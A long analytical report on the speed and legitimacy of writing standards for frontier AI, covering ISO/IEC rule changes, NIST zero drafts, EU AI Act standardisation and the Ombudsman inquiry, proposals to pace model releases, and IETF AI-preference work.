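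According to Acosta, Meserole wanted ISO's rigour "in a much shorter timeline". He was not asking the formal bodies to withdraw. In February 2026 he said that best practices for frontier risk should now become formal standards, and that an open standards body has a legitimacy that industry or government often lacks when acting alone. He expected general procedures for managing risk to last, but thought developers would have to update specific evaluations as models improved. He also praised ISO/IEC 42001 for staying useful as the technology changed.

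By June 2026 the Forum was itself working through a formal process. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for the unique risks of frontier AI, with Meserole's public support. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee, is doing the work. The critic most associated with the complaint about speed has therefore chosen a consensus body, though a national one.

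Meserole also represents an interested party. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that member firms fund the organisation through fees and that their representatives make up its operating board, though the Forum says it does not lobby. Those firms would benefit from a standard that matched what they already do. In comments to NIST, the Forum recommended separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, drawing on its own technical reports and similar practices, and suggested passing that guidance to SC 42. Meserole has noted that some US states require frontier developers to have a safety framework without specifying its contents. Whoever writes the standard may therefore decide, in effect, what those laws require.

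The recorded dates broadly support the complaint about speed, but the points above affect how much weight to give the Forum's view of what a good standard would contain. At the February panel, an audience member asked how the public could know that an industry-driven programme wouldn't just be an easy way to satisfy the industry. Barnhart replied that regulators would not accept a very abstract or weak standard as evidence of compliance. That answer is reasonable where a regulator checks compliance, but weaker where the standard is purely voluntary.

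### Who would write the norms instead

Roberts and Ziosi consider a more radical option, in which newer organisations replace the formal bodies entirely. There is a precedent in internet standards, where ISO had little success because support went to newer organisations such as the IETF. They reject the comparison because internet companies needed common protocols to do business. Safety standards mainly protect other people, so developers have less reason to write strong ones without outside pressure, and formal bodies already have links to the governments and certifiers that can apply that pressure. They also doubt that ISO's faster procedures would be enough, since consortia would still be quicker.

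They prefer a division of labour in which a formal standard sets out the general procedure and a faster partner writes the detailed technical specifications under it. For example, ISO/IEC could require a developer to test a model for hacking ability before release and record how the results affected its decision. A government institute or an engineering consortium would choose the tests and replace them when models became too capable for them.

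Some groups outside the formal standards bodies already do work, or plan to, that formal standards use or could use. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, reports that two parts of ISO/IEC's series on testing AI cite its benchmarks as examples. It describes its role as turning the broad objectives of ISO standards into precise measurements. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the institute plans to work with frontier developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

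*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes giving government institutes more of the standards work. It rates three possible groupings of countries for responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. A group with SC 42's broad membership rates high on legitimacy but low on the other two. The 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 agreement on AI safety, get the opposite ratings, and the brief suggests safety thresholds for frontier models as a suitable task for them. The ratings are the authors' judgements, but they imply a drawback to the proposal, since the group best able to set thresholds quickly would have the weakest claim to set them for everyone else.

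A division of labour also leaves much of the power with whoever writes the details. If the formal standard says only that a model must pass suitable tests, a partner can make the requirement meaningless by choosing easy ones. Roberts and Ziosi want closer links between the two kinds of organisation, partly to stop companies from choosing the most convenient rules, but they don't say who would reject a weak specification.

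Whether formal bodies should set norms for frontier models may soon become a practical question. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

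## The view that faster procedures can close the gap

Reformers want the formal bodies to keep setting standards for frontier models, and they think those bodies can work much faster. Meserole, for example, asked for ISO's rigour in less time. ISO and IEC have since rewritten their joint rules, effective 5 October 2026, and NIST is testing a way to draft much of a standard before a committee starts work.

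The argument for faster procedures is strongest when a project is only waiting. The security standard 27090 took 31 weeks to go from final draft to publication, and the vote needed only about six of them. If ISO and IEC had cut the other 25, nobody would have lost a chance to change the text.

ISO/IEC rules still allow long administrative delays. Once a committee agrees on a text, its secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit the enquiry draft. The central office may then take 12 weeks to send out a final draft and another six to publish the approved standard. Handling text that the experts have finished with can therefore take 34 weeks. At 2025's pace, one developer would make about three significant releases in that time. None of the safeguards that US policy requires, such as openness and appeals, depends on this handling time.

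People repeatedly told NIST that they needed some AI standards urgently, and that the work needed a wide range of expertise, much of which standards bodies don't usually draw on. NIST considers these demands especially hard to meet at the same time. Its answer is to collect the wider range of views first, so that the committee starts with a text that many people have already criticised.

### The ISO/IEC rules since October 2026

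A circular from ISO (2026) lists 20 main changes, most of them about how committees organise themselves. Five bear directly on speed.

| Change | Weeks or stages removed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter vote on a new project | 4 weeks (8 instead of 12) | The chair decides, after consulting the proposer and the central office |
| Chair can skip the committee draft | At least 8 weeks of comments, plus any later drafts | The experts already agree |
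| Adoption process for outside documents | Working draft, committee draft and final vote. A 4-week vote replaces the 12-week one on new projects | The text needs no immediate technical change |
| 36-month limit for reaching approval | None | One extension of up to 12 months, for International Standards and their amendments |
| 24-month limit on preliminary projects | None | Existing projects have until April 2027 |

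Committees could already take the first two shortcuts, but only by formal decision. Now the chair can decide. If a project uses both, and its enquiry draft needs no final vote because it passes without technical changes, the voting and comment periods fall from 38 weeks to 20. One developer makes about two releases in the 18 weeks saved. The saving is useful but small compared with the 34 to 57 months that the six AI standards took.

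Skipping the committee draft also removes the stage where most of the bargaining happens. Under the directives, chairs are to keep that stage if omitting it could harm consensus or quality, so the shortcut helps most with drafts that were unlikely to cause trouble. The risk guidance spent at least 15 months at this stage, and a chair could not plausibly have claimed that everyone agreed.

The central office enforces the time limits by cancelling projects that have not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the approval stage after 36. ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022 and reached its final draft on 12 March 2026, so it would have needed the extension. If work began before 12 March 2022, the office would have cancelled the project under the new rule even with the extension.

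The same change abolishes the old tracks, including those with 18-month and 24-month deadlines, though committees must still set the shortest target dates they can.

Preliminary projects, where a committee explores a subject before proposing a standard, now lapse after 24 months. This should remove ideas that nobody is working on, but it doesn't shorten active projects, because the preliminary period comes before the 36-month clock starts. A project could meet every deadline and still take more than six and a half years: two years as a preliminary item, three months in the vote on the proposal, four years getting to the approval stage and 24 weeks getting from there to publication.

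ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a blog post by a long-time member of the subcommittee that wrote 27090, predicts side effects. Committees may publish less mature standards because they run out of time to resolve comments, and they may avoid new subjects where agreement looks uncertain. A country that dislikes a project could also stall it on side issues until it expires. The post describes itself as one person's somewhat jaundiced opinion, but the rules do make such stalling possible. If two participating countries object to a secretariat's plan for moving a committee draft forward, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. SC 42 holds only two plenaries a year, so unless the working group arranges a call, two countries can delay a project by several months. Such a delay was a nuisance before projects had hard deadlines, but close to a deadline it could work as a veto,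 which objectors don't have under the directives.

### Adopting a document written elsewhere

The adoption process could save the most time. It replaces two older routes into the joint ISO/IEC system. One was fast-track, which sent an existing standard straight to the enquiry vote. The other was a procedure in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, for turning outside bodies' publicly available specifications into international standards.

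A participating country, the committee's secretariat or a closely linked outside organisation can propose a document from any source, with the consent of whoever wrote it. The committee votes for four weeks on whether to start, and two-thirds must agree. The text then goes to the normal 12-week enquiry vote, with the normal approval thresholds. If it passes, ISO and IEC have six weeks to publish it. These steps add up to 22 weeks, plus handling time. A consortium that expects to submit several documents can apply to become a recognised submitter, which requires a separate eight-week vote the first time.

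In twenty-two weeks, or about five months, one developer makes roughly two releases. But committees already had routes of this kind, so this one saves time only compared with the normal process. The twenty-two weeks also exclude the time the other organisation spent writing.

The adoption process is fast because it takes the text as it is. If a comment shows that the document needs an immediate technical change, the adoption ends, and the document is either dropped or enters the normal process. Less urgent comments wait for a future revision. Countries can therefore reject the document without being able to negotiate over it, and whether the result is open depends mostly on how the original organisation worked. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could in principle apply to be a submitter, and SC 42's members would then have to judge the organisation as well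 as its text.

Adoption also suits stable documents better than ones that change often. An organisation that keeps control of its document has to repeat the process for each revision. If it revised a test twice a year, votes and publication would take about 44 weeks of the year, so continuously updated standards need some other arrangement.

### Zero drafts at NIST

NIST announced its "zero drafts" project in March 2025. The name refers to a thorough draft that exists before a standards body has begun. According to NIST, the process runs as follows:

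1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones matter most, how wide each should be and what existing work to build on.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it selects.
3. After comments, it writes a full draft.
4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

Anyone can comment by email without joining a committee or paying to travel. Outside groups can also host listening sessions, and NIST gets input from its own AI consortium and a working group of federal agencies.

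NIST offered four topics and chose two, the documentation of AI datasets and models and the testing of AI systems. It published the testing outline in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September. That day it released the documentation outline, which was open for comment until 17 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on standard on documentation*. The first full draft came in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing a dataset or model and advice on filling them in. NIST took comments on it until 16 September. The testing document was still an outline at the end of July 2026, a year after NIST published it.

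Neither draft appears to have reached a standards body yet. Amironesei and Dunietz say the documentation draft will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it to SC 42, and SC 42 would have to accept it before the ordinary process could begin. To ease the transfer, they use ISO/IEC's drafting conventions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. NIST expects to contribute heavily after the transfer but to be "just one voice among many".

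The method has therefore taken 16 months to produce one full draft, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of speed. Even if everything goes well from here, publication would come in March 2028. That assumes NIST submits the document in December 2026, INCITS/AI passes it on at once, SC 42 approves the project after an eight-week vote and accepts the text without a committee draft, and the remaining steps take the 13 months in ISO's planning chart. ISO would record a development time of 13 months, easily the shortest of any standard in the earlier comparison, but three years would have passed since NIST announced the project, close to the 40 months that the management standard took.

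This comparison is a little unfair to NIST, because the 40 months exclude any work done before the formal start. NIST also spent part of the 16 months setting up a new process and choosing topics, which might go faster in a second round. Companies can already use the July draft if they accept that it may change. Still, the pilot has not been shown to save time. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads the agency's AI standards and guidelines group, describes speed and wider participation as things NIST is waiting to see.

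The choice of topics also limits the method. NIST looks for subjects with an established body of research because a committee is more likely to accept a draft based on it. The testing draft will therefore offer a general framework rather than concentrate on specific methods. So the process may speed up the durable parts of AI standards but leave the parts that change with each model for others to address.

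### Who gains from writing the first draft

A government agency that writes the first draft decides what the committee will debate. NIST's original topic allowed for documenting whole AI systems. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) narrowed the topic to datasets and models, and the July 2026 draft keeps that limit. The 2026 draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so the templates don't cover, for instance, a separate filter that screens a chatbot's answers.

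The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. Amironesei and Dunietz consider system-level practice less mature and leave it to future work, though they ask reviewers how the scope could expand without covering entire systems.

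Both positions are reasonable, but the narrower scope has an advantage once SC 42 has the text. To expand a project's scope, a committee needs a two-thirds vote of its participating members, which would be 30 of SC 42's 45 if all of them voted. Members can reject a narrow proposal or ask for changes before they approve it, but after that, the choice NIST made in 2025 is the default. Most of ISO27001security's complaints about 27090 concern its scope, which suggests how much this can matter.

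NIST also has national aims. In slides from March 2026, its goals include making the United States preeminent in AI technical and governance standards and combating the growing influence of adversaries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called the agency's work with industry on these drafts essential to keeping American leadership in AI. Delegates from other countries can read these statements, and some may vote against a good text because of where it came from, which would slow the process again.

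The objection is weaker than it looks in one respect, because somebody always writes the first draft. ISO and IEC expect whoever proposes a project to supply a working draft, or at least an outline. Hallensleben (2025), who chairs the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, points out in *Generative AI and international standardization* that full-time standards experts at large companies know the procedures best and find it easier to advance their employers' agendas. A draft from one of those experts may reach a committee without any public consultation. NIST publishes its drafts and the comments on them, which anyone can submit. That makes its influence easier to see, and probably easier to resist, at least on wording. The objection seems right on scope, though NIST could reduce the problem by sending the committee a list of what it left out and why, along with the main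 objections.

### The frontier risk project at INCITS

INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, deals directly with frontier models. INCITS opened the project to participants in June 2026. The framework is supposed to cover the whole process of managing these risks, which ANSI says include biological and cyber threats.

The same committee, INCITS/AI, would receive NIST's documentation draft. Its chair, Rohit Israni, also runs a company called CertientAI. Meserole was to moderate a session on the project at ANSI's summit in Denver in July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. This group is wider than the Frontier Model Forum alone, though a list of panellists is weak evidence of who is doing the drafting.

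ANSI's announcement has no target date or milestones, and INCITS does not appear to have published a draft since. It is too early to call the project slow. But because its supporters promise that risk management will keep pace with the technology, it ought to have a public schedule so that outsiders can tell whether it is working.

A national committee has one advantage, since fewer parties have to agree. If INCITS took 18 months, as NIST did with its Risk Management Framework, and SC 42 then adopted the text on the first attempt, an international standard could follow about two years after INCITS began work. That would be faster than any of the six ISO/IEC standards. The other countries in SC 42 would, however, receive a finished American text that they could accept or reject but not amend.

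### Smaller ways to save time

A committee that publishes a technical specification instead of a full standard can skip the committee draft, the 12-week enquiry and the final vote. It needs only one eight-week vote on the finished text. Together with the vote on the proposal, voting takes 20 weeks, or 16 if the committee uses the shorter proposal vote. A publicly available specification, meant for urgent market needs, requires only a simple majority both to start and to publish. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted, 23 votes would be enough to publish one, compared with 30 for a technical specification.

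Technical specifications can contain requirements, and a later standard can replace them. But fewer countries have to agree to them, because those outside the committee don't vote. A specification that passes 23 to 22 has a poor claim to consensus, and a government would have good reason to hesitate to cite it. For a testing method that may need replacing within two years, a technical specification looks like a sensible compromise. It has the same 36 months to reach approval as other projects, but it can't get the extension that they can.

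Monthly online meetings would shorten the wait for decisions. A question that has to wait for the next meeting waits, on average, half the interval between meetings, which is three months with plenaries every six months and about two weeks with monthly calls. A project with three such questions would save more than seven months. The real saving is probably smaller, because committees can also settle many things by correspondence.

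SC 42's online-only work during the pandemic is a poor test of whether meeting more often would help, because the calls replaced plenaries and may not have made meetings more frequent. More frequent meetings would favour people whose employers pay them to attend. The civil-society experts whom Roberts and Ziosi heard about, who had five hours a week to spare, might spend all five on calls and have no time left to read the drafts.

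In the IETF, a small design team often works out a design and brings it back to the group, which can change or reject it. This speeds up writing, since three people can agree on a sentence faster than 60 can, but it saves less time if the larger group then reopens every choice. The documentation draft has two named authors, and NIST still took ten months to get from the outline to the full text.

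The supply of capable people may matter more than the size of the team. Hallensleben wrote in late 2024 that SC 42's experts were fully occupied with its existing programme, so generative AI had received little attention. He also said that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were busy competing and gave their engineers little reason to spend time on standards. SC 42 now has a project on risks in generative AI, and leading developers have begun to take part. The 2026 rules let a committee appoint a separate editor for each project, which relieves the project leader of some work if the committee can find another volunteer.

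Implementing a draft while the committee is still writing it can expose mistakes before they reach a vote. A company could fill in NIST's model template for a product it already sells and report which fields made no sense. This works best where a trial can settle the disagreement, as with a data format, and helps less with disputes over how much risk is acceptable. Early users also gain a stake in the version they have built, which may make it awkward for the committee to change.

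### AI help with drafting

Language models can write a plausible clause in seconds, though they may not be able to remove most of the drafting stage. They could also translate drafts, sort hundreds of comments by topic and check that a standard uses its terms consistently. The last 13 months of ISO's process include preparing and translating text, which are promising uses for these models.

Agreement is a separate problem from speed, as an IETF dispute shows. Chong Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, used an AI system to express his ideas on a mailing list. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin recognised the style and stopped engaging. The two then wrote about the dispute together in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026). The paper covers emails, slides and chat messages, but not technical drafts, whose text raises additional questions about rights.

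Farrell mainly complains that people who use these tools never seem to ask what someone else meant. The tool picks an interpretation and answers as if that interpretation were certain. The messages are long and hard to parse, and the reader can't tell how much of the thinking came from the sender. He concludes that the only rational response for now is to treat such messages like spam, but admits this won't work if they become common or lose their recognisable style.

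Feng describes a more careful use. An AI assistant points out threads that may interest him, and he reads the original messages and decides what he thinks. The assistant may argue against his position. It then drafts his reply in English, and he revises it, sometimes several times, until it expresses what he meant. He finds that the drafts are often noncommittal where he had taken a side. Such help could make standards work more open to engineers who struggle with English, a benefit Farrell accepts.

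They tentatively recommend that participants form a position before using AI, check that the output still expresses that position, and be open about what they did. They are more certain that the IETF needs guidelines, because people might otherwise lose confidence in email discussion. They still disagree about whether it would be good if AI-assisted messages became impossible to recognise. Farrell doesn't expect the document to become an RFC.

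AI could speed up the process or slow it down. It makes objections much easier to write, but people still have to decide whether each one is right. In Resnick's example of the hundred recruited supporters, the chair could disregard their messages because they added no new argument. With a language model, each supporter could send a different, plausible argument. NIST seems to have foreseen something similar. The July 2026 draft asks reviewers to disclose any use of AI assistants and to make sure that their comments contain more than an assistant could easily supply.

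## The view that legitimacy takes time and releases should wait

Faster procedures save time partly by consulting fewer people, or consulting them less often. That matters little for a file format, but more in the EU, where a private committee is writing standards that companies will use to show that an AI system respects people's rights. Critics of that committee want more publicity, wider participation and closer supervision, all of which take time. If they are right, the law or model releases may have to be delayed until the standards are ready.

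A legislature that limited discrimination in hiring software would have to debate the limits in public and vote on them. When it leaves the details to a standards body, that body's consultations and appeals are the nearest substitute for that process. If the body drops them to save time, companies get a rule with legal effects, but the people it is meant to protect have had no say in it. Mistakes in a standard are also hard to undo once a law refers to it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, made a similar point about EU legislation in general, writing that "faster laws still require firm democratic foundations", according to The Good Lobby's *Record high complaints to the European Ombudsman*.

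### Standards as part of EU law

The legal support for this view comes from a building dispute in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre whose floors and ceilings cracked so badly that nobody could use it, and repairs cost €1.5 million. The company blamed pyrite in the crushed stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied. An Irish court agreed and found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a European standard, particularly on sulphur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether it could interpret such a standard, since a private organisation, CEN, had written it.

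The CJEU (2016) ruled that it could interpret the standard, which the Commission had requested to support a directive on construction products. A product that met the standard was presumed to conform to the directive, so its maker could sell it throughout the EU, and member states could not add requirements of their own. Because this presumption depended on the text of the standard, the court held that the standard formed part of EU law, even though a manufacturer could prove compliance in some other way. The judges also relied on the Commission's control over the work on the standard, which they described as "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission".

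If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it for free. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards body's copyright (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the groups won their appeal to the CJEU (*Public.Resource.Org*, 2024). The court found that the standards' legal effects created an overriding public interest in disclosing them, according to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024).

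The two rulings make it harder to argue that a standards body is a private group settling technical matters among its members, though neither concerned AI or set a minimum time for consultation. But both apply to finished standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Drafting, which takes years and is when the committee makes most of its choices, is a separate legal question.

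### What technical approval leaves out

The AI Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to be "acceptable", and no measurement can settle what is acceptable. Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. Galvagna (2023) argues in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

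A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the best evidence that slow scrutiny can improve a standard. The source is *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. According to an expert who sat on both SC 42 and the European committee, large technology companies pushed for the Europeans to use 42001 as their quality management standard. That would have been quick, because the text already existed. But in 42001 risk means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

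If a hiring model turns away qualified disabled applicants, a company using the first meaning of risk could list the likely lawsuits and weigh them against the money it saves. Under the second meaning, it has to reduce the harm to the applicants even if none of them would sue. The Commission found 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act, and the European experts agreed to go through the text line by line. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year, which seems reasonable for getting the meaning of risk right.

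But the same episode also counts against the view that time is enough. SC 42 had spent 40 months on 42001, and the expert said that nobody there had challenged the definition. A different group, which had a law to work from, exposed the problem. Some interviewees also suspected that large companies were deliberately delaying the European work to keep decisions at ISO.

More time would not solve every problem either. Most standards describe a process, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step while the harm remained. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate workers' rights or collective bargaining. Longer consultation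 would not make standards the right place to decide those subjects.

### Who writes the European AI standards

JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants from their own statements on LinkedIn, colleagues' posts that clearly described them as involved, and, in a few cases, conference profiles.

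| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The 55% figure combines corporations and consultancies. The list behind it is incomplete because the researchers could not confirm every expert's membership, and the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share would lie between 39% and 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online. That seems optimistic, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise this kind of work and civil servants mostly don't.

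In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that most of the experts came from industry. But a year later it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only participants can open, so outsiders can't see how many people replied or whether some of the independents are consultants. A published list of affiliations would settle most of this.

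The figures are also weaker evidence of dominance by the largest technology companies than the campaign group implies. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, and civil society had roughly as many representatives. The claim that a few companies dominate depends more on the interviews. One expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to make similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. An official on a national committee said that about 20 people follow the work there and at most five write the text.

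National committees matter because national standards bodies cast the votes. A few committees publish their membership, so their numbers are more reliable. Two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee came from industry.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

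Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions about the Commission's supervision of the work, public access to it and who took part. She singled out the Commission's statement in its January reply that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it, which she found hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* judgment.

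The European Commission answered in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because the same reply had mentioned its power to accept or reject finished standards. It now accepted a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail.

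It resisted the demands for openness. It argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover drafts, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It said it could not supply affiliations because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Applying the expert-group rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

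The last argument is partly sound, because a committee without AI companies would lack knowledge it needs. But requiring people to name their employer or client excludes nobody. On that point, the Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. A company's wish to take part anonymously seems a weak reason for secrecy when the standard will become part of the law.

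By April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was satisfied with much of what she had learned about supervision, but not with what she had learned about transparency. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the European Commission could legally demand more openness. Her *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union has not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

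The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later her office announced the outcome as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which gives more weight to the suggestions than to the finding.

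The decision therefore gives the critics partial support. Anjinho did not find that the Commission had neglected its duties. Her findings do not require the committee to work more slowly, and publishing a list of affiliations would take only days.

### What it costs to take part

EU law gives four organisations a special right to join European standards work, on behalf of consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. They can send experts to any technical committee or working group and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote. The Commission's average annual funding for them, covering all standards and not only AI, is:

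- €1.65 million for Small Business Standards
- €1.37 million for ANEC, the consumer group
- €833,000 for ECOS, the environmental group
- €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)

ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards of every kind, from emergency stops to hairdressers' gloves, and 14 to 17 experts on committees. In its slides in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), ETUC describes the business model as "pay to play". Unlike a company, a union cannot recover its costs by selling products that meet the standard. Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years. To influence the vote, it would have to work through 34 national bodies, but it does not have 34 experts. It can attach a formal opinion to a ballot, but its staff say this has "limited teeth".

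There are obstacles besides money. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Small firms can't spread their experts over several national committees as multinationals do. A consumer group would roughly double its costs by following the same subject at ISO, where it has no automatic right to a place. Poorer countries outside Europe have no vote in JTC 21, so their main forum is SC 42, where they reportedly often abstain.

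These groups have still gained some influence. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

Shorter deadlines hurt volunteer experts more than large companies. If reading a draft, consulting members and writing comments takes 50 hours, a volunteer with five hours a week needs ten weeks, which fits into a 12-week vote but not an eight-week one. A company with two full-time people needs less than a week, so it can meet either deadline.

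However, a longer project isn't necessarily fairer. The Commission's evaluation found that the length of the process and the cost of staying in it are among the main difficulties for these organisations. A union that can pay for only two years of meetings would have to drop out of a four-year project. Such groups need long comment periods within a short project, which mostly means cutting the idle time between stages, as the reformers also want.

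### Proposals to slow the releases

Standards would also fall less far behind if new models arrived more slowly. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes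 a general pause.

Neither the letter nor the plan was a proposal for standards bodies, and the waiting period would do little for them. It restricts a developer's internal use of a model, so the company could presumably sell the model during the wait. Even if the rule added 90 days to every release interval, one developer would still make about eight significant releases, instead of 18, in the time ISO and IEC took to write 42001. Ninety days is enough time for one 12-week vote on a finished draft, but it is a more realistic period for testing a model against an existing standard.

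The mandatory assessments could matter more, because a law that requires them needs an agreed way to carry them out. Developers would then have a reason to help finish a testing standard, much as the AI Act has drawn them into standards work.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because large developers can pay for assessments whose cost might ruin a smaller rival, and it resembles Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about JTC 21. But the wait would mostly restrict the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge would be harder to answer if the law adopted tests from the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, since the companies would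 then be writing the tests for their own models.

### Products on sale in the meantime

The main problem with waiting is that companies keep selling AI systems while a committee deliberates. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's dates but not the sale of the products, so people who apply for jobs or benefits go without the Act's protections in the meantime. A better standard in three years would do little for those harmed now. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that biased algorithms in the Netherlands, the UK and Australia falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud.

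Delaying a release means nobody faces an unregulated system, but people also lose whatever good it would have done. Delay could be acceptable for a new system that decides who gets welfare payments, because a wrong refusal does serious damage and an older procedure is still available. It is much less practical for general-purpose chatbots, which more than a billion people already use.

Making releases wait for a standard also changes companies' incentives to delay it. A developer that can sell freely until the standard appears has little reason to hurry the committee. If new releases must wait, newcomers will want the standard quickly, but a company with an older product already on the market could keep competitors out by prolonging the committee's debate.

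A law could avoid some of this by starting its duties on a fixed date, whether or not the standard is ready. Companies would then have to show compliance in another way, which *James Elliott* recognised as possible for construction products. Large developers could probably manage that, but a small firm would find it harder to work out what "acceptable" risk means without a standard, so it would need a temporary substitute from the government. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" for this purpose. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but was not planning to write common specifications.

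## Does delay come from procedure or from disagreement? Preference signals for AI training

A standard can be late because finished text is waiting for a ballot, a translator or the next meeting. ISO/IEC 27090 lost most of 31 weeks to such waits. A standard can also be late because the people writing it want different things, or can't find words for what they want. Faster procedures shorten the first kind of delay. It is harder to tell whether they help with the second, because most projects have both kinds.

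The IETF's AI Preferences working group is close to a clean test of whether delay comes from procedure or from disagreement. The group is writing a standard that lets websites state whether AI companies may use their content, for instance to train models. It has no ballots and hardly any mandatory waiting. It planned to finish in under eight months, but after nearly two years it is still working on drafts.

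### What the signal is for

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists which parts of the site crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) may visit. Owners can't use it to limit what a company does with a page afterwards. If a company uses the same crawler for its search engine and for training its AI models, a newspaper that blocks the crawler to stay out of the training data may also disappear from the search results.

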